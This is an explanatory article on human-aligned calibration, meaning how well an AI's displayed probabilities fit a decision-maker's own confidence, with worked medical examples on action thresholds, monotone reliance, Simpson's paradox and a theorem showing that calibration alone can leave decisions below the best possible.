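# Human-aligned calibration: AI confidence that fits the decision-maker's own confidence

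## The setting: a person, an AI probability and a yes-or-no decision

Human-aligned calibration is a condition on the probabilities an AI system shows to a person making a decision. Ordinary calibration requires the probabilities to match observed frequencies, so the outcome should occur in 30% of the cases in which the system shows 30%. Human-aligned calibration also requires that if the person and the system are both at least as confident of the outcome in one group of cases as in another, the outcome is at least as frequent in the first group. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez introduced the condition in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) to explain why people often make poor use of AI advice that is calibrated in the ordinary sense. In this literature, "alignment" means this statistical relation between two confidence values, not agreement between an AI's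 goals and human values.

The theory deals with yes-or-no decisions about yes-or-no outcomes. For example, a doctor must decide whether to prescribe an antibiotic to a patient with a sore throat. The drug helps if the cause is a streptococcal infection, but otherwise the patient bears the side effects with no benefit. *How do physicians decide to treat*, a study of how doctors act on uncertain diagnoses, uses this case as an everyday example. Suppose the clinic has software that reads the patient's record and displays a probability of infection.

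### The decision and its notation

Y is 1 if the patient has the infection and 0 if not, and T is 1 if the doctor prescribes and 0 if she does not. Each combination has a utility u(T, Y), which can include the patient's health, the cost of the drug and anything else the doctor should consider. The utilities below are invented, on a scale where 100 is best.

| | Infection (Y = 1) | No infection (Y = 0) |
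|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic (T = 1) | 80 | 90 |
| No antibiotic (T = 0) | 50 | 100 |

The doctor examines the patient before seeing any output from the software. Her confidence at this point that Y = 1 is the human confidence H. It takes a few ordered levels, such as low, medium and high; Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez cite behavioural studies in which people's confidence moved in distinct steps rather than continuously. The software then displays the AI confidence B, a number between 0 and 1, and the doctor considers both confidences when she decides. The model allows two patients with the same H and B to fare differently, for example because resources are short on one of the days.

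Many classifiers display a label together with a confidence in that label ("no infection, 70% sure"), whereas B is always the probability that Y = 1. The label "infection" at 70% therefore gives B = 0.70, and "no infection" at 70% gives B = 0.30. Conversely, a B above 0.5 means the label "infection" with confidence B, and a B below 0.5 means "no infection" with confidence 1 − B. The conversion loses no information, but the two kinds of confidence are easy to confuse because they can move in opposite directions. If the software's confidence in "no infection" rises from 70% to 90%, B falls from 0.30 to 0.10. In the theory, rising confidence refers to confidence that Y = 1.

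### Why the person stays in the decision

There would be little reason to have the doctor decide if she had only the information the software uses. The model therefore splits the available information into features x, which are available to both the person and the software, and features v, which are available only to the person.

Radiology has many examples of v, the information that the person has and the AI lacks. Radiologists in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* described reading an X-ray together with the patient's age, clinical details and earlier images, while the AI tool had only the one image. Doctors in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* similarly complained that the tool marks a patch on the lung as abnormal even when it has improved since the previous image, which is good news. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial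 Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the clinical history (the treating doctor's indications, the vital signs and the laboratory results). Radiologists made better diagnoses when they had the history. The AI in the experiment did not use it, and such histories are hard to collect for training for logistical and privacy reasons.

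A person can add useful information even when the algorithm is the better forecaster. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) gives the example of an expert who sees two variables, only one of which is available to the algorithm. The algorithm may be more accurate because she uses the shared variable poorly, but her judgment can still carry information about the second variable that no algorithm could extract from the first.

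Such arrangements aim for complementarity, where the human and AI together do better than either alone. Private information can make this possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) pointed out that many earlier studies had reported gains from AI explanations only in settings where the AI was much more accurate than both the person and the team, so letting the AI decide alone would have worked even better. In its own experiments, with 1,626 users on three tasks, teams did beat both the person and the AI. However, Malone, Vaccaro and a co-author pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments and found, as MIT Sloan reported, that the combinations did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone.

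### The action threshold

How sure should the doctor be before she prescribes? Let p be the probability of infection given everything she is using. Prescribing has expected utility p · u(1,1) + (1 − p) · u(1,0), and not prescribing has p · u(0,1) + (1 − p) · u(0,0). Prescribing is the better choice exactly when

p · [u(1,1) − u(0,1)] > (1 − p) · [u(0,0) − u(1,0)].

The left bracket is what the drug gains for a patient who has the infection, and the right bracket is what it costs a patient who does not. Solving for p gives the action threshold c:

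c = [u(0,0) − u(1,0)] / ([u(0,0) − u(1,0)] + [u(1,1) − u(0,1)]),

or the cost divided by the sum of cost and gain.

With the figures in the table, the gain is 80 − 50 = 30 and the loss is 100 − 90 = 10, so c = 10/40 = 0.25. At p = 0.40, prescribing is worth 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 10 = 6 points more than not prescribing. At p = 0.10, it is worth 6 points less. The software's label changes at 0.5, so when B = 0.30 it displays "no infection, 70% sure". A doctor who goes by B should still prescribe, because 0.30 is above c.

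Medicine has long used this formula, known there as the threshold model. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give Pauker and Kassirer's classic version as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which here is 1/(1 + 3), again 0.25. The threshold varies widely with the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* observes that clinicians may treat malaria, which can kill quickly, on a fairly small probability, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy. The formula assumes that the utilities do not change with the probability. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when the disease is the very event the treatment should prevent, such as the recurrence of a blood clot. They also note that doctors' real thresholds often differ from the calculated ones, so c is the threshold a decision-maker with these utilities should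 use and may not be the one she applies.

The derivation needs only that both brackets be positive, which is all that *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) assumes. The 2023 paper also required u(1,1) > u(1,0), which the table violates because a patient with an infection is worse off than one without, even on the right drug. The extra requirement is harmless because measuring each outcome against what would have happened without the drug satisfies it without changing c or any best decision. The table's top row becomes 30 and −10, and its bottom row becomes 0 and 0.

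### What calibration secures when B decides alone

An AI confidence is calibrated if, for every value b that it takes,

P(Y = 1 | B = b) = b.

Suppose the software assesses 300 patients and displays 0.40 for 100 of them and 0.10 for the other 200. It is calibrated if 40 patients in the first group and 20 in the second have the infection. A developer can only approximate this with finite data, but studying the perfect case shows the most that calibration can achieve.

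Calibration does not guarantee that a probability is useful. Software that displayed 0.20 for all 300 patients would also be calibrated, since 60 of them have the infection, but it would not help the doctor tell which patients are infected. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) makes the same observation about constant forecasts.

If the doctor decides from B alone, however, calibration is all she needs from the displayed number. She must then make the same decision for all patients with the same displayed value b, and the average result of that decision depends only on the fraction of them who have the infection. Calibration makes that fraction equal to b, so she does best to prescribe when b is above c and not when it is below.

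The 300 patients allow a complete check, because two displayed values leave only four possible rules (setting aside coin flips). Count each result in points gained over giving nobody the drug:

| Rule | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Prescribe at 0.40 only | 40 × 30 − 60 × 10 = 600 |
| Prescribe to nobody | 0 |
| Prescribe to everybody | 60 × 30 − 240 × 10 = −600 |
| Prescribe at 0.10 only | 20 × 30 − 180 × 10 = −1,200 |

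The threshold rule necessarily does best. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* states that when predictions are calibrated, no rule for turning them into actions has a higher payoff than acting as if they were correct. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives the example of using a rain forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella, also with a threshold of 0.25. The threshold that maximises the utility a person would predict from the forecasts also maximises, among all threshold rules, the utility she actually gets. This is a strong practical argument for calibration, since a user can set her threshold from her own stakes without studying the forecaster's record.

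### What changes when human confidence enters

The doctor will not base her decision on B alone, and she should not, given what she may know from v. People do weigh their own confidence. In an exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants rated their confidence in an initial answer on a five-point scale before they saw the AI's answer. They then adopted the AI's answer in 81.8% of trials when their confidence was lowest and in 35.9% when it was highest.

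Before looking at the screen, the doctor might have put her confidence at "low" for 50 of the 100 patients for whom the software displays 0.40, and at "high" for the other 50. If 5 of the first 50 and 35 of the second 50 have the infection, the software is still perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 100 have it. But the infection rate is 10% in the "low" half and 70% in the "high" half, so 0.40 is the wrong probability for both. With c at 0.25, the doctor should choose "no" for the "low" half, even though 0.40 is well above the threshold. If she does, the gain rises from 600 points to 35 × 30 − 15 × 10 = 900.

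The quantity to compare with c has become P(Y = 1 | H = h, B = b), the chance of infection given both confidence values. Calibration fixes only its average over the levels of human confidence:

b = Σₕ P(H = h | B = b) · P(Y = 1 | H = h, B = b).

In the example, this is 0.40 = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.70. Other splits with the same average would be equally calibrated. Calibration holds for the whole group that shares a displayed value, but it can fail for a subgroup that the decision-maker can identify. A better model of the shared features x would not necessarily help, because the split may come entirely from v.

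In this example, the doctor's confidence points the right way, and she makes better decisions by using it. Calibration does not guarantee this. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that with some perfectly calibrated AIs, every rule that makes a yes more likely as either confidence value rises does worse than the best possible rule.

### The puzzle of calibrated advice

The theory began with a puzzle in experimental results. If calibrated probabilities are the right input to a decision, people who receive them should decide well, but often they do not. A 2020 study reviewed in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) found that displaying the model's confidence brought people's trust closer to the model's actual performance but was not enough to improve the joint decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou reported in 2022 that in some settings people decided better with uncalibrated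 probabilities than with calibrated ones.

The radiologists fit the pattern, although that experiment studied AI probabilities in general and did not test calibration. The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the participants, but seeing them did not improve diagnoses on average. They helped when the AI was highly confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of their own readings, even though both were based on the same X-rays.

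Errors of that kind surely explain part of the problem, but it is harder to believe that people cannot read confidence values. Over repeated trials, participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) learned to correct for an AI that was overconfident, for one that was underconfident, and even for one whose higher confidence went with lower accuracy. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez look for the rest of the problem in the displayed number. They argue that a user can make none of these errors, see a calibrated probability, and still have no sensible way of using it that leads to the best decisions.

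## Monotone reliance: what the theory means by a rational user

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a decision-maker rational if a rise in either their own confidence or the AI's never makes them less likely to act. Suppose a doctor is 0.7 confident that a patient would benefit from a treatment, the software also displays 0.7, and she treats. If both values had been 0.8 and nothing else had changed, she should also have treated. "Monotone reliance" is a more neutral name for this behaviour, since it is debatable whether rationality requires it.

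### The definition

A decision rule π has three inputs: the human confidence h, the AI confidence b, and a term w for anything else about the decision-maker that affects her choice. Its output is 1 if she acts and 0 if she does not. The rule is monotone if, for all pairs with h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

π(h, b, w) ≤ π(h′, b′, w) for every w.

The output is always 0 or 1, so the inequality rules out only acting at the lower pair and not acting at the higher one when w is the same.

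A monotone rule sets one cut-off on the displayed probability for each level of human confidence, and the cut-off never rises as human confidence rises. The doctor might prescribe from 0.40 upwards when her own confidence is low, from 0.25 when it is medium and from 0.10 when it is high. If she raised the medium cut-off to 0.50, the rule would no longer be monotone, because a patient with a displayed probability of 0.40 would get the antibiotic if the doctor thought infection unlikely, but not if she thought it somewhat more likely.

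The definition does not compare pairs in which one confidence is higher and the other lower, such as "low" with 0.40 and "high" with 0.10. It therefore does not specify how much weight each confidence deserves, and it allows many bad rules. A doctor who ignores the software, always obeys it, or prescribes to everybody is monotone. The radiologists who gave the AI's predictions too little weight may have been monotone too.

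### The argument for calling it rational

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez justify the word "rational" with the example of the doctor at 0.7 and 0.8 rather than a derivation. A derivation would need premises about utility, what stays fixed in the comparison, and what the user believes.

The utility premise is that acting becomes more attractive as the chance of Y = 1 rises. This follows from the action threshold. A doctor who should prescribe at one probability should also prescribe at any higher one if the stakes are the same.

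The comparison must also hold "everything else fixed", a phrase Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez take from the study of causation. A doctor who treats one patient at 0.7 but not another at 0.8 because the second is allergic to penicillin has not broken the rule, since the stakes are different. But the condition can be hard to meet, because the software's number rises only when something in the patient's record is different, and that difference may also change how reliable the doctor's own impression is.

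The important premise is therefore that the user believes the chance of Y = 1, given both confidence values, does not fall when one value rises and the other stays the same. This does not follow from how each value behaves separately. If the software is calibrated, infection is by definition more common at higher displayed values, and if the doctor is any good, it is more common when her confidence is high, but each of these trends is an average over the other's confidence.

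Bayes' rule shows when the step from averages to pairs is safe. Writing odds for p/(1 − p),

odds(Y = 1 | h, b) = odds(Y = 1 | b) × P(h | Y = 1, b) / P(h | Y = 0, b).

The last ratio is the weight of evidence in the doctor's own confidence. Among the 100 patients for whom the software displayed 0.40, the doctor's confidence was "high" for 35 of the 40 with the infection and 15 of the 60 without it. The ratio is 0.875/0.25 = 3.5, which raises the odds of infection from 2/3 to 7/3, a probability of 70%. If each confidence level had its own multiplier that stayed the same at every displayed value, such as 3.5 for "high", then a higher calibrated b would always mean a higher chance of infection. If the multipliers also increased from "low" to "high", the premise would hold in full.

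The multipliers are constant when the two confidences are independent among infected patients and among uninfected ones. That is rarely true when a doctor and a program examine the same record. The radiologists assumed something similar when they treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

### A user who knew the chance for every pair

In Bayesian decision theory, a rational person works out the probability of the outcome from all the information she has and acts if that probability is above her threshold. If she knew P(Y = 1 | H, B) for every pair of confidence values, she would decide separately for each pair. Corvelo Benz and colleagues define the optimal policy this way, and it does not depend on the order of the confidence values.

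Suppose the two halves of the 0.40 group are reversed, so that 35 of the 50 "low" patients have the infection and only 5 of the 50 "high" ones. This could happen during an outbreak of glandular fever, which can cause white patches on the tonsils much like those of a streptococcal infection. If the doctor's high confidence came mostly from such patches, it would mislead her about these patients. The software is still calibrated, because 40 of the 100 are infected. Four rules are possible at this displayed value:

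| Rule at 0.40 | Monotone? | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe at "low" only | No | 900 |
| Prescribe at both levels | Yes | 600 |
| Prescribe at neither | Yes | 0 |
| Prescribe at "high" only | Yes | −300 |

A doctor who knew these rates would prescribe only at "low". This is consistent with Bayesian reasoning, since "high" now cuts the odds of infection to a sixth of what they were. But under the definition of monotone reliance she is irrational, while a doctor who never prescribes and gains nothing is rational.

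The theory's results therefore concern users who must find a rule without this joint knowledge, which nearly all users lack. Four levels of human confidence and ten displayed values make 40 pairs. To estimate the infection rate of one pair to within five percentage points, near a threshold of 0.25, a doctor would need to know the outcomes of about 290 patients. For all 40 pairs, she would need about 11,500 patients, even if they were spread evenly across the pairs.

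A Bayesian without such records would start from a prior belief about the rates. If she expected the chance of infection to rise with each confidence value when the other was held fixed, her first decisions would be monotone. She would give up monotone reliance if enough cases went against it. This seems to be the best defence of the definition, but it supports monotone reliance only as a reasonable starting point, not as a requirement of rationality.

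### "Rational", "natural" or "discoverable"

The proofs use only the definition, so calling the user "rational" does not change them, but it does affect how readers interpret them. The word makes the failure of calibration sound like a paradox in which perfect advice and a perfect user still produce bad decisions. There is no paradox in the Bayesian sense of "rational", because a rational user who knew the rates would make the best decision that the two confidence values allow.

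Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez move between a stronger and a weaker claim. They write that a rational decision-maker with certain calibrated AIs "can never take optimal decisions", and elsewhere that she is "unlikely to discover" the best policy. The stronger claim always holds for anyone who keeps to monotone rules. The weaker one is a prediction about learning, and their 2023 results do not establish it because they don't model how a user searches for a rule.

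Later papers by the same group use the word "rational" more carefully. In the 2026 follow-up, Corvelo Benz and colleagues put it in brackets. In *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) describe the earlier definition as implying that an expert's decisions are, on average, "monotonically consistent" with both confidences. They place this beside other kinds of consistency that psychologists study, such as test-retest reliability. Such consistency is a modest virtue, and a person may have good reason to depart from it.

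Calling monotone reliance "natural" makes it a claim about how people behave. The negative result then means that, with some calibrated AIs, people who read confidence values in the ordinary way cannot reach the best decisions. This is still a serious problem for designers, who have to build for actual users, but its extent depends on how many people read the values this way and how firmly they stick to it.

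"Discoverable" refers to how easily a user can find the best rule. With 40 pairs there are 2⁴⁰ possible yes-or-no rules, more than a trillion, but only 1,001 of them are monotone in both confidences. If the best rule is one of these, a user has far fewer rules to search through, though that alone does not prove that people will find it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues have since shown that a learner can gain from considering only rules that are monotone in AI confidence at each level of human confidence, of which there are 14,641 here. They leave open whether also requiring monotonicity in human confidence would make learning even faster.

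Of these readings, "natural" seems to fit the 2023 results best, and it is the one that behavioural data can test most directly.

### How people use the two confidences

The review *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that people generally follow an AI more when it is more confident, and that the difference between the AI's confidence and their own also influences reliance. The simplest way to use that difference is to follow whichever of the two is more confident in its answer. If both confidences are probabilities of Y = 1, this means acting when they add up to more than 1. A doctor at 0.80 would overrule software at 0.30, because she is 80% confident of infection and the software is only 70% confident of no infection. The rule is monotone, but it implies a threshold of 0.5 for everyone and ignores the stakes.

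Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested the idea on existing data from four tasks: dating paintings, spotting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing whether someone's income was above a certain level. Participants gave their confidence before and after seeing the AI's. The average change in their confidence rose with the AI confidence they were shown, whether they had started at low, medium or high confidence. This held even in tasks where the actual frequency of Y = 1 did not always rise with the AI confidence. People seem to have responded to the number itself, as we would expect from the belief premise.

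The result covers only half of the definition. It shows that final confidence rises with the AI's confidence, but the same pattern of shifts could appear whether or not final confidence also rises with the person's initial confidence. The result also concerns stated confidence rather than decisions, although final confidence would determine the decisions of anyone who acts only when it is above a fixed level.

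The card game in the 2025 study fills both gaps. Participants guessed whether a hidden card was red or black, saw the AI's probability of red and guessed again. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that the share of final guesses for red rose with both the participants' initial confidence in red and the AI's. They sorted initial confidence into four levels and left out combinations with ten or fewer data points.

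Initial guesses also rose with initial confidence, but this is weak evidence. The preprint's screenshots show that participants saw a reminder of the confidence they had just stated when they made their guess, which probably encouraged consistent answers. The result for final guesses is more informative because nobody told participants how to combine their first impression with the AI's number.

Keeping to monotone rules would have lowered people's accuracy in the game only slightly. In the preprint's appendix, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculate the best monotone guess for each combination of confidences and compare it with the best guess for someone who knew the chance of red in every combination. The fully informed guess had mostly the same accuracy across the experimental groups. The best monotone guess was less accurate in the less aligned groups, but the difference was barely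 noticeable.

### Averages and individuals

All of these findings are averages over people, and a monotone average does not show that each person is monotone. Of ten people with low confidence of their own, one might guess red only when the AI displays 0.30, and the other nine only when it displays 0.60. The share of red guesses would rise from 10% to 90%, even though one person did the reverse of what the definition requires.

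In *Learning to Trust*, participants had no useful information of their own and judged whether an AI was right from its stated confidence alone. Most began by expecting higher confidence to mean higher accuracy, which again supports the word "natural". In the group where higher confidence meant lower accuracy, participants' average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% over 50 trials. But the paper classed 44% of that group as non-learners because their accuracy over the last 20 trials did not exceed 60%. The fitted model suggests that the learners came to treat higher confidence as a sign of lower accuracy, while the non-learners ended up, on average, hardly responding to confidence at all. Ignoring confidence is still monotone, so the learners were the ones who abandoned monotone reliance.

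The card game could not have settled the matter for individuals. Each participant played 24 rounds, while the four levels of human confidence and twelve displayed values make 48 combinations. Even with more rounds, no experiment could observe the same person making the same decision at two different pairs with w unchanged. What data can test is the weaker condition that follows from the definition,

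E[T | H = h, B = b] ≤ E[T | H = h′, B = b′],

which means that the share of decisions to act never falls when both confidences stay the same or rise.

The negative result about calibration holds even under the weaker condition. The proof by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez uses only the probability of acting at each pair, so it also applies to a group of people whose decisions are monotone on average. It assumes that whatever makes people decide differently at the same pair is unrelated to the outcome. That assumption would fail if, for example, the more skilled members of the group also relied on the AI differently. A limit on the group's average result does not apply to each member, since someone who has learned where the confidences are misleading can do better than any monotone rule.

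## Why perfect calibration is not enough

A user who keeps to monotone rules may find that none of them is the best rule, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated. Theorem 3 of the 2023 paper by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez states that there exist decision problems in which

- the AI confidence B is perfectly calibrated,
- Y = 1 never becomes less frequent as the human confidence H rises, and
- every monotone rule has a lower expected utility than the best rule that uses H and B.

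A decision problem here consists of a population of cases, a person, an AI and a set of utilities. According to the theorem, there are some decision problems, though not necessarily all, in which every monotone rule fails. This is much stronger than saying that each monotone rule fails in some problem or other, which is obvious, since a doctor who never prescribes does badly in most clinics.

The condition on H excludes a doctor whose higher confidence goes with a lower overall probability that Y = 1. Formally, it requires that P(Y = 1 | H = h) ≤ P(Y = 1 | H = h′) whenever h ≤ h′.

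### The three-level example

The proof in Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez starts with a case that has three levels of human confidence and three displayed values. It uses only two infection rates, P⁻ below the action threshold and P⁺ above it, and works for any such pair. For example, if P⁻ = 0.2 and P⁺ = 0.8, and a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, then the threshold c is 0.5 and expected utility equals accuracy.

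Six combinations of confidence occur, each for one sixth of the patients. The table gives the infection rate for each, and a dash marks a combination that never occurs.

| Human confidence | AI level 1 | AI level 2 | AI level 3 | All patients at this human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1) | 0.2 | – | – | 0.2 |
| Medium (2) | 0.2 | 0.8 | – | 0.5 |
| High (3) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **Displayed value** | **0.4** | **0.5** | **0.8** | |

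The calibrated values are (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8)/3 = 0.4 at level 1, (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5 at level 2 and 0.8 at level 3. The infection rate rises with the doctor's confidence, from 0.2 at low to (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5 at medium and (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6 at high. If she expressed her three confidence levels as these rates, she would be perfectly calibrated too.

Each of them alone is right 60% of the time. The software's best answer at 0.4 is "no", which is right for 60% of half the patients. At 0.5 either answer is right for half of a third of them, and at 0.8 "yes" is right for 80% of the remaining sixth:

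1/2 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.60.

The doctor's sum has the same three terms in reverse order.

Someone who knew the rate in every cell would act in the three cells at 0.8 and not in the three at 0.2, with an accuracy of 0.80. Writing a cell as (human level, AI level), this means acting in (2,2) but not in (3,2), where the displayed value is the same and the doctor is more confident. No monotone rule allows that. A monotone rule that acts in one cell of the table must also act in every occupied cell further right, further down, or both, which leaves only eight rules:

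| Cells in which the rule acts | Cells it gets wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3,1), (2,2), (3,3) | 0.50 |
| (3,3) | (3,1), (2,2) | 0.60 |
| (3,2), (3,3) | (3,1), (2,2), (3,2) | 0.50 |
| (2,2), (3,2), (3,3) | (3,1), (3,2) | 0.60 |
| (3,1), (3,2), (3,3) | (2,2), (3,2) | 0.60 |
| (3,1), (2,2), (3,2), (3,3) | (3,2) | **0.70** |
| All except (1,1) | (2,1), (3,2) | 0.60 |
| All | (1,1), (2,1), (3,2) | 0.50 |

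A cell is "wrong" if the rule makes the less accurate of the two decisions there, and each wrong cell lowers accuracy by 0.10. The best monotone rule has one wrong cell and an accuracy of 0.70. Mixing rules at random does not help, because the accuracy of a mixture is an average of the accuracies in the table.

### The general argument

The proof needs only one displayed value at which the infection rate is above c for patients at some level of human confidence and below c for patients at a higher level. In the example, that value is 0.5, and the two levels are medium and high.

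In those two cells, a monotone rule cannot act more often at medium than at high. If it acts less often at medium, swapping the two frequencies improves both cells. If it sometimes acts and does so equally often in both, acting less often at high is an improvement. If it never acts in either, acting at medium is an improvement. These changes leave every other cell as it was, so any monotone rule has a better alternative. The same argument works for one level of human confidence and two displayed values. This also occurs in the example, where the infection rate among patients at the high level of human confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.2 as the displayed value rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

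We can also work out how much a monotone rule must lose. In a cell with infection rate p, the worse decision costs (gain + cost) × |p − c| per patient, where gain and cost are the two brackets from the derivation of the action threshold. Let m₁ and p₁ be the share of patients and the infection rate in the cell that should get the drug, and m₂ and p₂ those in the cell that should not. Every monotone rule then falls short of the best rule by at least

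(gain + cost) × min{ m₁(p₁ − c), m₂(c − p₂) }.

In the three-level example, this is 2 × 1/6 × 0.3 = 0.10, exactly the gap between 0.80 and 0.70.

Using a finer confidence scale does not solve the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez extend the construction to any number of human confidence levels from two up, and to any larger number of displayed AI confidence values.

### How an average hides the reversal

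The software's 0.4 is the average of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 across the doctor's levels of confidence, and its 0.5 is the average of 0.8 and 0.2. Of the values the software displays, only 0.8 is still correct once the doctor's confidence is known. Software that took her confidence into account could display 0.2 or 0.8 in every cell, and conditional calibration makes this correction.

The doctor's confidence has the same weakness. Overall, the infection rate is higher among patients for whom her confidence is high (0.6) than among those for whom it is medium (0.5). But among patients for whom the software displays 0.5, the rate is 0.2 when her confidence is high and 0.8 when it is medium. The overall rate for her high-confidence patients is still 0.6 because infection is more common among those for whom the software displays one of the other two values.

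Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes it as an association that appears, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into subgroups. In one of its examples, from early Covid-19 data, the share of cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China, yet within every age group it was higher in China. Italy's cases included more old people, who were more likely to die in either country.

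In its standard form, the paradox requires every subgroup to depart from the overall trend in the same way. The three-level example doesn't, since at a displayed value of 0.4 patients in the high group are infected more often than the others. A reversal at a single displayed value is enough for the theorem, but the two rates must lie on opposite sides of the action threshold. If they were 0.9 at medium and 0.6 at high, the doctor should treat both groups anyway, and the reversal would do no harm. The same doctor and software can therefore fail for one treatment and work perfectly for another. With the rates in the table, a monotone rule is optimal if c is below 0.2, when everybody should get the drug, or above 0.8, when nobody should.

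### When B is the true probability given the record

The failure can remain even when the software does not group together patients whom a better model would separate. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show this for B = P(Y = 1 | X), the exact chance of infection given everything in the record, which they note has typically been the ultimate goal in machine learning.

In the three-level example, suppose there are only three kinds of record, found in half, a third and a sixth of the patients, and the software displays the exact infection rate for each. More training data could not improve these numbers. The variation within each kind of record comes from the doctor's private information v. Perhaps the second kind belongs to students during an outbreak of glandular fever, when white patches on the tonsils again mislead the doctor, although in her other patients they usually do mean a streptococcal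 infection. The software has no data on the patches and correctly displays 0.5 for these students.

The paper's own construction lets the displayed probability vary continuously. It ranks records on a scale from 0 to 1 and divides the scale into equal bands, one more than the number of confidence levels the doctor can have. Her confidence is always at its lowest level in the lowest band and at its highest level in the highest band. In each band between, her confidence is at one level for half the patients, whose infection rate is above c, and at the next level up for the other half, whose rate is below c. Both rates rise along the scale, so higher confidence still goes with more infection overall. For example, at one point in a middle band, the infection rate might be 0.76 for the patients with her lower confidence level and 0.16 for those with the higher one. The software would display the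 average, 0.46, which is the exact probability of infection given the record.

The failure here depends on the doctor's private information. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez attribute the variation in her confidence among patients with the same record to both v and random noise, but noise alone could not cause the problem. If her confidence told her nothing about infection beyond what was in the record, the exact probability would stay correct at every level of it:

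P(Y = 1 | H = h, B = b) = b.

The problem also could not arise if she used her information perfectly. If H were the exact probability given x and v, it would remain correct whatever the software displayed, and she could ignore the software. So when the AI has an exact model of the record, the theorem is about people who know something the AI does not but use it imperfectly. That probably describes most experts, who are also the people for whom AI assistance makes most sense.

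Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez point out that the argument applies equally to a human colleague who gives advice as a probability.

### What "suboptimal" means

The 2023 paper presents the theorem under the heading "Impossibility of AI-Assisted Decision Making Under Calibration" and states in its conclusion that in some cases a rational user "will always take suboptimal decisions". Both phrases overstate the theorem. "Suboptimal" means only that the average utility is below that of the best rule. In the three-level example, the best monotone rule is right in five of six cells, and its accuracy of 0.70 is well above the 0.60 that the doctor or the software achieves alone. So complementarity is possible even where the theorem applies.

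The best monotone rule always does at least as well as applying a threshold to B alone or to H alone, since each of these is itself a monotone rule. The theorem therefore cannot explain why people with AI assistance often do worse than the AI on its own.

This matters for how we read the evidence in the 2023 paper. In its reanalysis of existing data, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez compared confidence values by AUC, which measures how well a value separates positive from negative cases across all possible thresholds. Participants' confidence after seeing the AI's had a higher AUC than the AI's confidence in only one task of four. For dating paintings, for example, it was 82.0%, against 86.7% for the AI. The paper counts these results as empirical support for Theorem 3. They are consistent with it, but participants could have matched the AI by simply adopting its number, which is a monotone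 rule. Something else must have kept them below it, such as giving the AI too little weight. (Whether a way of combining two calibrated judgments can avoid falling below both is the subject of a separate no-free-lunch theorem.)

### How common and how costly the failure is

In the theorem, there are "infinitely many" such decision problems because the proof works for any two rates with one on each side of the threshold. This is no evidence that such problems are common, but it does mean that the example doesn't depend on its exact numbers. With c = 0.5, for instance, replacing 0.2 and 0.8 with 0.3 and 0.7 changes the displayed values but not the conclusion.

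Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that their constructions are "very stylized to facilitate the proof", with conflicts at almost all confidence values, but reply that less stylised cases also qualify because one conflicting pair of cells is enough. This is a good answer to the objection that the failure requires a bizarre pattern, but a milder pattern also causes a smaller loss. Suppose the two cells each contain 1% of the patients and have infection rates of 0.55 and 0.45. By the formula above, the unavoidable loss is 2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one additional wrong decision per thousand patients. The theorem would still apply, but hardly any clinic could detect a loss this small.

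How much a monotone rule loses also depends on the stakes. With the antibiotic's threshold of 0.25, the rates 0.2 and 0.8 in the three-level example still lie on opposite sides, so the best monotone rule still falls short of the best rule. Compared with giving nobody the drug, the best rule gains 11 points per patient and the best monotone rule gains about 10.7. The monotone rule gains less only because it treats a group whose infection rate, 0.2, is just below the threshold.

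Random simulations are a poor guide to how often these reversals happen with real doctors, whose confidence is not random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Pavlides and Perlman that puts the probability of the standard form of Simpson's paradox at no more than about 3%. A reversal at one displayed value is a much weaker requirement. If the infection rates at two levels of human confidence were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, they would fall in the wrong order on opposite sides of a 0.5 threshold a quarter of the time.

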